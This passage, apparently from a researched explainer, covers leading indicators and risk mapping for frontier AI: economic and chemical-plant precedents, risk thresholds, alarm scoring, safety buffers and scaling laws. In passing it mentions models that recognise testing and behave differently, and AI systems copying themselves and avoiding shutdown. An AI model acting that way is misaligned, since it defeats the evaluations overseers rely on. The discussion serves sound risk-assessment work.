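# Leading indicators of AI model risk, and how to tell whether risk mapping is improving

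## What leading indicators and risk mapping are

A leading indicator is a measurable sign that changes before an outcome of concern, early enough to allow a response. A lagging indicator records the outcome, or its causes, only after the fact. In AI safety, the outcome is usually some harm that a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) could do or help to do. If the worry is that criminals will use such a model to break into computer networks, a rising score on a test of hacking skill is a candidate leading indicator, and a count of break-ins that investigators have traced to the model is a lagging one. The count is better evidence of harm, but it is available only after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback when the damage is irreversible.

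A leading indicator is useful only if its lead time is longer than the response time. Lead time is the time between the sign and the outcome it warns of, and response time is the time needed to put safeguards in place once someone has seen the sign. Any delay in noticing or believing the sign reduces the time left to respond. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that risks such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks may take considerable time and money to address before release. A sign that appears a week before release may therefore come before any harm but still leave too little time to put safeguards in place.

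### Origins in economics

The use of leading indicators began with the study of business cycles. In late summer 1937, as the United States entered one of the steepest recessions on record, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau Jr. asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization, which statistical series would best show when the recession would end. In six weeks, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns reviewed about 500 monthly and quarterly series and chose the 21 they considered the most reliable signs of recovery.

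Moore (1983) recounts this history in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* and examines whether such lists held up. Moore, an economist, had drawn up a revised list in 1950 from data ending in 1938. He backtested it on the business cycles of 1948 to 1975, comparing its predictions with what then happened. The leading series turned down before the economy in 89 percent of comparisons at the later peaks, up from 80 percent in the older data. They turned up before the economy in 71 percent of comparisons at the later troughs, down from 81 percent.

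The lead times were much less steady. On average, the leading series turned 21 months before the August 1957 peak but only 6 months before the November 1973 peak. A remedy that took ten months to work would have been in time for three of the six peaks.

Economists also found early on that a single series can both lead and lag. Bond yields appeared at both the top and the bottom of Mitchell and Burns's ranking, and *When Lagging Indicators Lead* (Moore, 1983) explains why. Yields rose some time after business revived, because firms then wanted more loans. But yields had fallen before the revival, and cheaper borrowing had helped to cause it. A series is therefore leading only relative to a particular event.

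A test score can lead one event and lag another. Suppose a developer tests how well a newly trained model can attack a practice network. The score leads misuse by outsiders, who have not yet had access to the model. It lags the training, which has already used the computing power and produced the ability, now stored in a file that a thief could copy. The score is early enough for a company deciding whether to release the model, but a regulator or board that wants a say before training starts needs an earlier indicator, such as the amount of computing power the developer has reserved.

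### The chain from inputs to harm

Several steps separate the first purchase of chips from an injured person or a crippled hospital, and people can measure something at each one. The table below uses network attacks as an example.

| Link | What happens | One possible indicator | What the indicator leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A developer assembles computing power, data and staff | Computing power used in the largest training run | Whether the model will have this particular ability |
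| Capability | The trained model can carry out steps of an attack | Score on a practice network | Whether people can get the same results outside the test |
| Access and use | People obtain the model and some try to misuse it | Accounts flagged each month for attempted attacks | Misuse of copies that the developer cannot see |
| Failing safeguards | Refusals, monitoring or account bans do not stop an attempt | Share of trial attacks by hired testers that get through | Whether real attackers are more skilled or more patient |
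| Harm | An attacker breaks into a real network | Confirmed break-ins traced to the model | Break-ins that nobody traced |

Indicators higher in the table generally give earlier but less certain warning. Computing power is easy to measure, and more of it has so far accompanied greater capability. But the Frontier Model Forum calls it an imperfect proxy, because better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, while many large models have only harmless abilities. It recommends using computing power at most as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. A capability test measures the hazard more directly, though it can miss how people will use the system once they have it.

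Real cases do not always pass through the links in this order. An attacker who steals the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, gains access even if the model was never released. An AI system acting on its own initiative can do damage without a malicious user. A useful risk map therefore has to include several paths to harm, and a count of flagged accounts covers only some of them.

Risk mapping means identifying what could go wrong with a model and tracing the steps from its capabilities to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Mapping belongs mainly to identification, when an organization looks for sources of risk, possible events, existing controls and the consequences if those controls fail. During analysis, the organization estimates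 how likely and how severe those consequences are. A map with probabilities and sizes of harm attached to its steps is a risk model.

A company has to map its risks before it chooses indicators. Otherwise, it may collect several numbers about capability and none about safeguards, and have no way of noticing the gap.

### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

AI developers have turned parts of such maps into published company policies called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework states which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

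Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model counts as dangerous unless the developer adds safeguards. In the version METR surveyed, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Google DeepMind's framework shows the link to risk mapping most plainly. The company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm through one of them.

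An alert threshold is set below a capability threshold, so that crossing it is a warning that the capability threshold may be near. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. Developers need this buffer because they test models at intervals, and a model can improve between tests through further training or because users find better ways to work with it. The buffer expresses lead time as an amount of capability. It has to be wide enough that, at the rate models are improving, developers have time to respond before a model reaches the capability threshold.

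### Banks and chemical plants

Banks arrived at a similar idea through operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, staff errors, broken systems or outside events. The Basel Committee's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk* (2003) gave banks and their supervisors a common set of principles. One tool banks use to manage this risk is the key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the size of a risk, with a trigger value. For example, a bank might count failed payments each week and require a manager to step in when the count reaches a set level. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) describes a 2014 review which found that banks had not adequately put several of the principles into practice. The committee thought banks needed more guidance on some tools, including key risk indicators.

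Chemical plants are a closer parallel to AI because their worst events are also rare and several barriers keep an error from becoming a disaster. Much of what the industry now does about indicators goes back to an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on March 23, 2005. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without drawing any out, while faulty instruments failed to show the rising level. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off safely, and formed a vapor cloud that caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

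The refinery had been doing well by the figures its managers watched. Its recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 the site reported a "best ever" rate to a senior BP executive, and six days before the explosion its head told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". Meanwhile, losses of containment (leaks, spills and other escapes of material) rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process-safety action items that the site closed fell from 95 to 79 percent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP tracked the leaks but did not manage them.

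The injury rate was misleading because most injuries at a refinery come from falls, crushings and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, notes that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce in 2004 for the improved rate, which excluded deaths, although three people died at the site that year. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated a fall in complaints about rude answers as evidence that its model could not help anyone build a weapon.

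We can't tell from one refinery how often a rising number of leaks leads to an explosion, and investigators looked at these numbers already knowing that one had happened. But the leaks, unlike most of the injuries, were failures of the same barriers that failed in March 2005.

### The tiers of RP 754 and Hopkins's objection

After the accident the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard with both leading and lagging indicators. The institute published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. Its four tiers run from the most lagging to the most leading, as Keim (2012), in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, explained to the board:

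- Tier 1: serious losses of containment, such as a release that kills someone or a fire with direct costs of at least $100,000.
- Tier 2: lesser losses of containment, such as a fire costing between $2,500 and $100,000.
- Tier 3: challenges to safety systems that stopped short of such an event, for example a process that went beyond its safe operating limits.
- Tier 4: operating discipline and management, for example the share of safety training that staff completed on schedule.

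The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (3rd ed., 2021) describes Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for nationwide public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 as intended for use inside a plant. Tier 1 and 2 events can be defined more exactly. A fire above a fixed cost means the same thing at every refinery, so companies can divide the number of events by hours worked and compare the rates. Tiers 3 and 4 cover barriers and management systems, which differ from site to site and therefore need different indicators.

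Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial accidents, doubts that the distinction between "leading" and "lagging" indicators is very useful here. An independent panel that reviewed BP's refineries had criticized the company for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins replies that the injury rate failed because it measured the wrong kind of safety, and would have failed even if BP had received the figures sooner. The panel's main recommendation was to count fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, which are all lagging indicators by its definition.

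Hopkins finds the same confusion in a 2006 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. For a plant's safety alarms, managers can count how many tests staff carried out on schedule, how many alarms failed a test, and how many failed when the plant needed them. An alarm that fails a test is a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition but a lagging one under its distinction between inputs and outcomes. Hopkins concludes that the label is "ultimately of little consequence" and that what matters is whether a number measures how well the controls work. Keim quoted the passage with approval when presenting the tiers. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), an engineering body's guide that follows the same scheme, describes the line between leading and lagging as "indistinct" at Tiers 3 and 4.

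The objection is strongest when the aim is to judge how well an organization manages safety, because a count over the past year can often show that. It is weaker when someone has to decide whether to release a model next month, because the time left to act then matters most. Hopkins allows for this by urging companies to act on warning signs even when they are too odd or too rare to count. His example is an unusual cold-temperature incident that preceded the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia. Stating which outcome an indicator leads or lags also clears up much of the confusion he describes. For example, a failed alarm test comes after the fault in the alarm but, with luck, well before a fire.

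Hopkins chooses among indicators by how often the events they measure happen. When harmful events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate, that rate is the best measure. If deaths in a country's coal mines stay level, more safety audits do not amount to improvement. When years pass without a harmful event, the best measure is the closest precursor that happens often enough to count. Hopkins puts failures in use ahead of measures of activity, partly because activity is easy to inflate. For example, a plant can train more people by shortening the course. The gravest harms that developers fear from AI have no annual rate. By his rule, the next best measure is safeguards that fail in real use, then safeguards that fail under test, and only then the number of tests a company has run.

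## How to choose an indicator and set its alarm level

Hopkins's rule helps a company decide what to count, but the company still has to decide how high the number may go before someone must act. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set this limit by working backward from the amount of harm society is willing to accept. Most of them work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, and they took much of their method from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

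### From a risk tolerance to a trigger

The method begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally this combines probability and severity in a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given sum in damage. If the harm is hard to express in money, the tolerance can limit the probability of a specific event instead. For example, a developer might accept at most a 10 percent yearly chance that someone damages critical infrastructure with a model's help.

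Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had stated a tolerance in this form. Each company's choice of safeguards implied one, but outsiders could rarely work out what it was. Even *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives advice on setting such limits but sets none itself.

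Next, the developer builds a risk model. Nuclear engineers use two kinds of diagram for this. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches forward through each safeguard that might work or fail. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For an AI model, each step in the risk model has to be specific enough to measure, such as a criminal group using the AI to find a flaw in a company's software.

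The developer derives pairs of indicators from the risk model. Each pair consists of a key risk indicator (KRI), usually a score on a capability test, and a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works. If the KRI reaches its trigger value, the KCI must reach its required value.

The hard part is connecting a test score to real harm. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. The survey might ask which hacking tasks a model would have to pass before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks then make up the test, which ties its score to an estimate of real harm.

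*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes three kinds of KCI. Containment KCIs measure how hard the model is to steal. Deployment KCIs measure how well safeguards hold up in use, for example by counting the conversations that get past the model's refusals each month. Assurance KCIs are for models that a developer can no longer argue are too weak to do harm, so the developer must show that they won't. As of early 2025, no one had demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance of this kind for large language models.

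The last step is to enforce the rule. The developer keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release. It also watches for outside changes, such as criminals using AI more. If the KRI reaches its trigger and the developer can't meet the required KCI, it has to stop development until it can.

### One pair worked through

The same paper gives a fictional example. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain level 3 on a scale of security against theft. This keeps the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year.

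The example leaves out the arithmetic that connects the three numbers, but a simple risk model can supply it. The figures are illustrative. Suppose the only path to harm is that criminals steal the model and use it, and experts estimate that criminals with a model that scores 60 percent would have a 20 percent chance of causing that much damage within a year. The yearly risk is then the chance of theft multiplied by 20 percent, so the chance of theft has to stay below 5 percent a year to keep the risk below 1 percent. Level 3 is the right requirement if there is evidence that it keeps the chance of theft that low.

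Any two of the tolerance, the capability and the safeguard determine the third. If a better model raised the criminals' chance to 50 percent, the chance of theft would have to stay below 2 percent. If the best available security could only hold the chance of theft to 10 percent, the developer would have to limit the model's capability so that the criminals' chance stayed below 10 percent. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice capability is often the only one of the three a developer can adjust.

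The developer also has to divide the tolerance among all the paths to harm. If it reserves half of the 1 percent for misuse by paying customers, half is left for theft, so the limit on theft falls from 5 to 2.5 percent. The developer then needs a second pair with a deployment KCI.

The result depends on the accuracy of the experts' estimate. If the true figure were 40 percent instead of 20, a developer that just met the 5 percent limit on theft would be running a 2 percent risk, twice its tolerance. The paper acknowledges that such links between capability and risk are still hard to quantify.

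Companies have been slower to specify the safeguard half of the pair. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0 percent for quantitative deployment KCIs, because it contained none, and 25 percent for basing its pairs on risk modeling. The developer had paired capabilities with safeguards but had not shown in advance that the safeguards would be strong enough.

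### Scoring an alarm

A trigger value turns an indicator into an alarm, and economists have long scored such alarms. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) tracked measures such as a country's exports and treated an extreme value as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. They then classified each month as a hit (a signal followed by a crisis within that window), a false alarm (a signal with no crisis), a miss (no signal before a crisis) or a correct silence (no signal and no crisis).

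Tests of AI models can be scored the same way. In the illustrative table below, 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Alarm stays silent | 5 misses | 855 correct silences | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

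The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. Here it is 95/950 divided by 45/50, or about 0.11. An alarm that sounded at random would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. For each indicator, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the lowest ratio.

Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, rebuilt this system at the U.S. Federal Reserve and extended it to 28 countries and 91 crises. The ratios ranged from 0.26 to 2.7, and the real exchange rate, a currency's value adjusted for price differences, had the best one. But it came only 15th when Edison ranked the indicators by the share of crises preceded by at least one signal. It had signaled month after month before some crises, which produced many hits, but had not signaled at all before many others.

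A developer could make the same mistake by counting tests instead of models. Suppose it tests one dangerous model 20 times during training and the alarm sounds every time, but it tests four other dangerous models once each and the alarm never sounds. The hit rate is 20 out of 24 if the developer counts tests, but only one out of five if it counts models.

### What an alarm means, and what silence means

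The hit rate in the table is 90 percent, but a model that sets off the alarm is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. Of the 140 models that set it off, only 45 are dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same result from the probabilities, starting with the prior, the chance of danger before the test, which is 5 percent:

- After an alarm: (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140, or about 32 percent.
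- After silence: (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.860, or about 0.6 percent.

The first figure is low because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 9, from 1:19 to 9:19. This multiplier is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio, so the ratio determines how far an alarm should move someone from their prior odds.

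The prior is unlikely to stay at 5 percent as models become more capable. If it rose to 20 percent, the same alarm would mean a 69 percent chance of danger, and no alarm would still leave a chance of nearly 3 percent. A developer that kept responding to the absence of an alarm as it did with earlier models would be taking more than four times the risk, even with the same test.

A second test can help. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, alarms from both raise the chance from 5 to 81 percent. But two AI tests often err for the same reason. For example, if the testers don't know how to get a model to perform at its best, it may do badly on both.

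### Weighing misses against false alarms

Whether a 0.6 percent chance of danger is low enough depends on what each kind of error costs. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, argue that a noise-to-signal ratio below 1 is therefore not enough to make an indicator useful. They give misses a weight θ between 0 and 1, and false alarms the rest:

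Loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

An indicator is useful only if acting on it gives the decision-maker a lower loss than always acting or never acting would. Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, adds the event's base rate (how common it is) to the loss calculation.

The 1,000 models in the table show why this matters. Suppose needless safeguards on a safe model cause a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of M units. Using the test leads to a total loss of 5M + 95 units, from 5 misses and 95 false alarms. Never using safeguards leads to a loss of 50M, and using them on every model leads to a loss of 950. The test gives a smaller loss than never using safeguards if M is above about 2, and a smaller loss than using them on every model if M is below 171.

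If a missed model could lead to mass deaths, M may well be above 171. The developer should then put safeguards on every model in the group without waiting for an alarm. A more accurate test might later justify exceptions.

Decision-makers should choose how to weigh false alarms against missed events before they look at the data. According to von Schweinitz (2017), economists usually choose thresholds by picking the values that would have worked best in past crises. Such thresholds shift as new data arrive and perform worse on new cases than on old ones. One of his alternatives is to set the threshold beforehand, based on how willing the decision-maker is to accept false alarms. Campos and colleagues also set the tolerance before they set the trigger.

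### Lead time and the safety buffer

None of these scores measures how early the alarm came. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System*, note that their ranking treated a signal one month before a crisis the same as one 12 months before, so they separately calculated how many months ahead each indicator first signaled. Drehmann, in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, adds that a good indicator should also be stable. Managers will be slow to act on an alarm that keeps switching on and off.

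For AI models, an alarm that leaves less time than the response requires should count as a miss.

The safety buffer is meant to prevent such misses, and a developer can calculate how wide it must be. Suppose that ability doubles every 4 months, tests come every 6 months and safeguards take 2 months to put in place. In the worst case, a test finds the model just below the alert threshold and triggers no alert. The next test comes 6 months later, and the safeguards are ready 2 months after that. Ability doubles twice in those 8 months, so the alert threshold can be at most a quarter of the dangerous level.

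If ability doubles every 2 months instead, it doubles four times in the same 8 months, and the alert threshold must be at a sixteenth. The general formula is:

Alert threshold = capability threshold ÷ 2^((test interval + response time) / doubling time)

If the dangerous level is the ability to complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the alert threshold is 10 hours in the first case and 2.5 hours in the second. The formula requires a scale like this, on which doubling has a clear meaning. It doesn't work for percentage scores, because a score of 60 percent can't double.

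More frequent tests shrink the buffer. With ability doubling every 2 months, testing every 2 months instead of every 6 would raise the alert threshold from a sixteenth back to a quarter. Preparing safeguards early also helps. Campos and colleagues recommend that, before the final training run, developers finish their risk models, set their thresholds and predict which safeguards they will need.

Other problems call for a wider buffer. Tests may understate a model's ability because of weak elicitation, meaning that they fail to draw out its best performance. If they show only half the true ability, the alert threshold has to be halved again. The formula also assumes steady growth, but a new model may be far ahead of the last one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* therefore calls for tests both after set increases in training compute and at fixed intervals. The tests at fixed intervals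 are meant to catch gains from better prompts and tools, which require no further training.

The doubling time has to come from measured trends, because an error in it can greatly distort the alert threshold. A developer that assumed 4 months when the true figure was 2 would set the threshold four times too high. But if the threshold is as low as a sixteenth of the dangerous level, the alarm can sound 8 months early, and it will also sound for models that never become dangerous.

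### Choosing indicators by how much they would change forecasts

These calculations assume that a company already knows which indicators to watch. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to choose among many candidates. The outcome of concern was human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of prediction. Each person first estimated the chance of extinction. They then named events that would change this estimate, usually at three successive dates, and gave a new estimate for each event if it happened. These estimates form a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how an earlier event would change the probability of extinction. The researchers turned the suggested events into 75 forecasting questions with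 exact rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimates of extinction if it did or did not happen.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. It depends on both the size of a change and its probability. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 4 percent. Event A has a 10 percent chance of happening. It would raise the estimate to 22 percent, and its absence would lower it to 2 percent. The expected change is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.6 percentage points. Event B would raise the estimate to 50 percent but has only a 1 percent chance. Its absence would hardly move the estimate, so the expected change is about 0.9 points. By this simple version of the measure, A is the better indicator, even though B would change the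 estimate more if it happened.

McCaslin and colleagues report a scaled version, which is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that the answer is expected to remove. The top question scored 6.3 percent and was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. The second scored 3.6 percent and was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28 percent. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

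The measure doesn't account for how early a warning comes. Forecasters would learn a lot about the risk of extinction from large-scale deaths, the subject of the top question, but those deaths would come too late to warn of mass harm. A company using this method should therefore first remove any indicator whose lead time is shorter than the company's response time, then rank the rest.

The forecasts were also quick judgments by a small group, and they were about beliefs, which may be wrong. The researchers propose checking, as questions are settled from 2030 onward, whether people change their minds as they predicted.

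People who disagree about AI also want different evidence. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, another project of the institute, the questions that mattered most to worried participants tended to concern alignment, or whether AI systems reliably do what people intend. Lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harm mattered more to skeptics. Both groups gave weight to one question, which was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Either side would find such a result harder to dismiss, so people should lose less time arguing about whether to believe the alarm.

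### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

A ranked list of indicators does not show how several of them combine into a risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two proposals for working this out, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Members of the team had helped develop both proposals.

In a scenario-based model, analysts trace particular attacks from start to finish. For each one, they estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete every step and how much damage they do. They use past data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then use an AI model's test scores to estimate how much it would change each number. The AI model might bring in more attackers, let each one attack more often, make individual steps more likely to succeed or increase the damage. Since every estimate is uncertain, a computer draws values at random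 from the plausible ranges thousands of times and combines the results into a range for expected damage per year.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. One variable might be the model's hacking skill, another the quality of a target's defenses, and the last whether the risk crosses a limit that regulators have set. When a new test result or incident comes in, Bayes' rule updates all the connected probabilities.

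The network's main advantage is that it can represent steps that succeed or fail together. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If one underlying skill decides all five, it succeeds 50 percent of the time, so assuming independence would make the risk look 16 times smaller than it is. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

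But the tables in a network grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts have to supply most of them because there is little data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Scenario models cover only the attacks that someone thought to include, so their total is better read as a minimum.

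Which risk model to use depends on the decision. A scenario model is better for deciding where to add a safeguard because it shows which step of an attack is the bottleneck. A network that focuses on one limit is better for deciding whether an AI model has crossed it. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and comparing the results. The developer may only need to know which safeguard would help most, and two models can identify the same one even if their estimates of yearly damage differ widely.

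### Three objections

Critics can object that catastrophes are too rare to calibrate indicators or their alarm levels. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but no one has a record of AI catastrophes, and a history without any is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a developer had released 20 models without a catastrophe, and each carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be as high as 14 percent per model at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it was below 1 percent would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe.

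When an event is too rare to calibrate on, analysts can use something more common, as Hopkins advises for industrial plants. Alessi and Detken did this in finance. Banking crises were too few to study well, so they looked at booms in property and share prices, and found 45 whose aftermath they could measure. Analysts can also check a risk model in parts. Developers already run trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and such a trial can test one step of a scenario. Varying each estimate also shows which ones the result depends on.

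These replies answer only part of the objection, because checking each step doesn't show that the steps fit together as the model assumes or that the model includes every path. Even with 91 crises to learn from, Edison's system often missed crises or predicted ones that never came, and she recommended it only as a supplement to ordinary monitoring of each country. A risk model for AI catastrophes has far less evidence to draw on, so its estimates should have wide margins of error, and the tolerance should be set with those margins in mind.

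A second objection is that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to manipulate it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. BP's injury rate improved when bonuses depended on it. With paired indicators, a developer benefits from a low score on the capability test, which avoids triggering the rule, and from a high score on the safeguard test. It can get a low capability score by making little effort to draw out what the model can do.

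*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* tries to prevent this by requiring tests that estimate the upper limit of a model's ability, using at least as much elicitation effort as a real attacker would. It also calls for independent groups to check the methods and run their own tests. Secret test questions and several indicators would make gaming harder still. But participants in the 2026 workshop raised two problems that honest outside testing alone can't solve. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. And once most models get nearly full marks, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Developers therefore have to replace tests regularly, which makes it harder to compare scores over time.

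The last objection is that capability thresholds are easier to use than estimates of risk. A developer can measure a model's capabilities in its own lab before release. To estimate risk, it also has to guess how many criminals will try to misuse the model and how well their targets will defend themselves. A precise figure based on such guesses can inspire more confidence than it deserves.

Jackson and colleagues reply that capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. A capability threshold alone can't show whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In the theft example, if twice as many criminal groups could use a stolen model, the chance of serious damage might rise from 20 to nearly 40 percent. Security that met the tolerance last year would then no longer meet it.

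The two approaches work best together. A developer can use a risk model to decide where to set the capability threshold and how strong the safeguards must be, then use the threshold for everyday decisions. The risk model has to be revised when its assumptions change, and most of the workshop's participants thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision. If the estimates are too uncertain to support a number, the developer can still set the threshold by judgment, but it should write down the assumptions behind the threshold so that someone can notice when one stops being true.

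## Forecasts from trends and experts, checked against what happened

The width of a safety buffer depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve, and so does a regulator's decision to give companies two years to prepare. Many people publish such forecasts, but a forecast is evidence only once it can be compared with an outcome. By late 2026, enough outcomes were known to check both forecasts that extend a measured trend and forecasts that rest on expert judgment.

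### Training compute

Training compute is the earliest sign anyone can watch. It is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, which is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the run. A developer therefore knows it before training begins, and outsiders can estimate it from chip orders. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would perform 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

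Legislators like training compute as a measure because it is available early. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating the threshold.

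A fixed threshold goes out of date because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose they cut it to a third each year. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would then take about 10²⁴ in 2026, and a model that had it would fall well below the European threshold. The threshold also covers large models that are harmless.

### Scaling laws and the dispute over emergent abilities

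Compute becomes more informative when a formula connects it to a model's performance. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60 percent has a loss of 0.51.

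In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. It was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of a model's size, N (its number of parameters), and the amount of training text, D (in tokens):

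Loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The last two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The 1.69 is a floor set by the unpredictability that remains in the text however good the model is.

OpenAI tested such a law with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but it could not predict performance on every task. One task tested whether models could judge past decisions without being misled by how they turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

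Researchers were already arguing about how common such surprises were. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The GPT-3 family, for instance, could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. The paper concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

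Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, as the figures below assume, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets a whole ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

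| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

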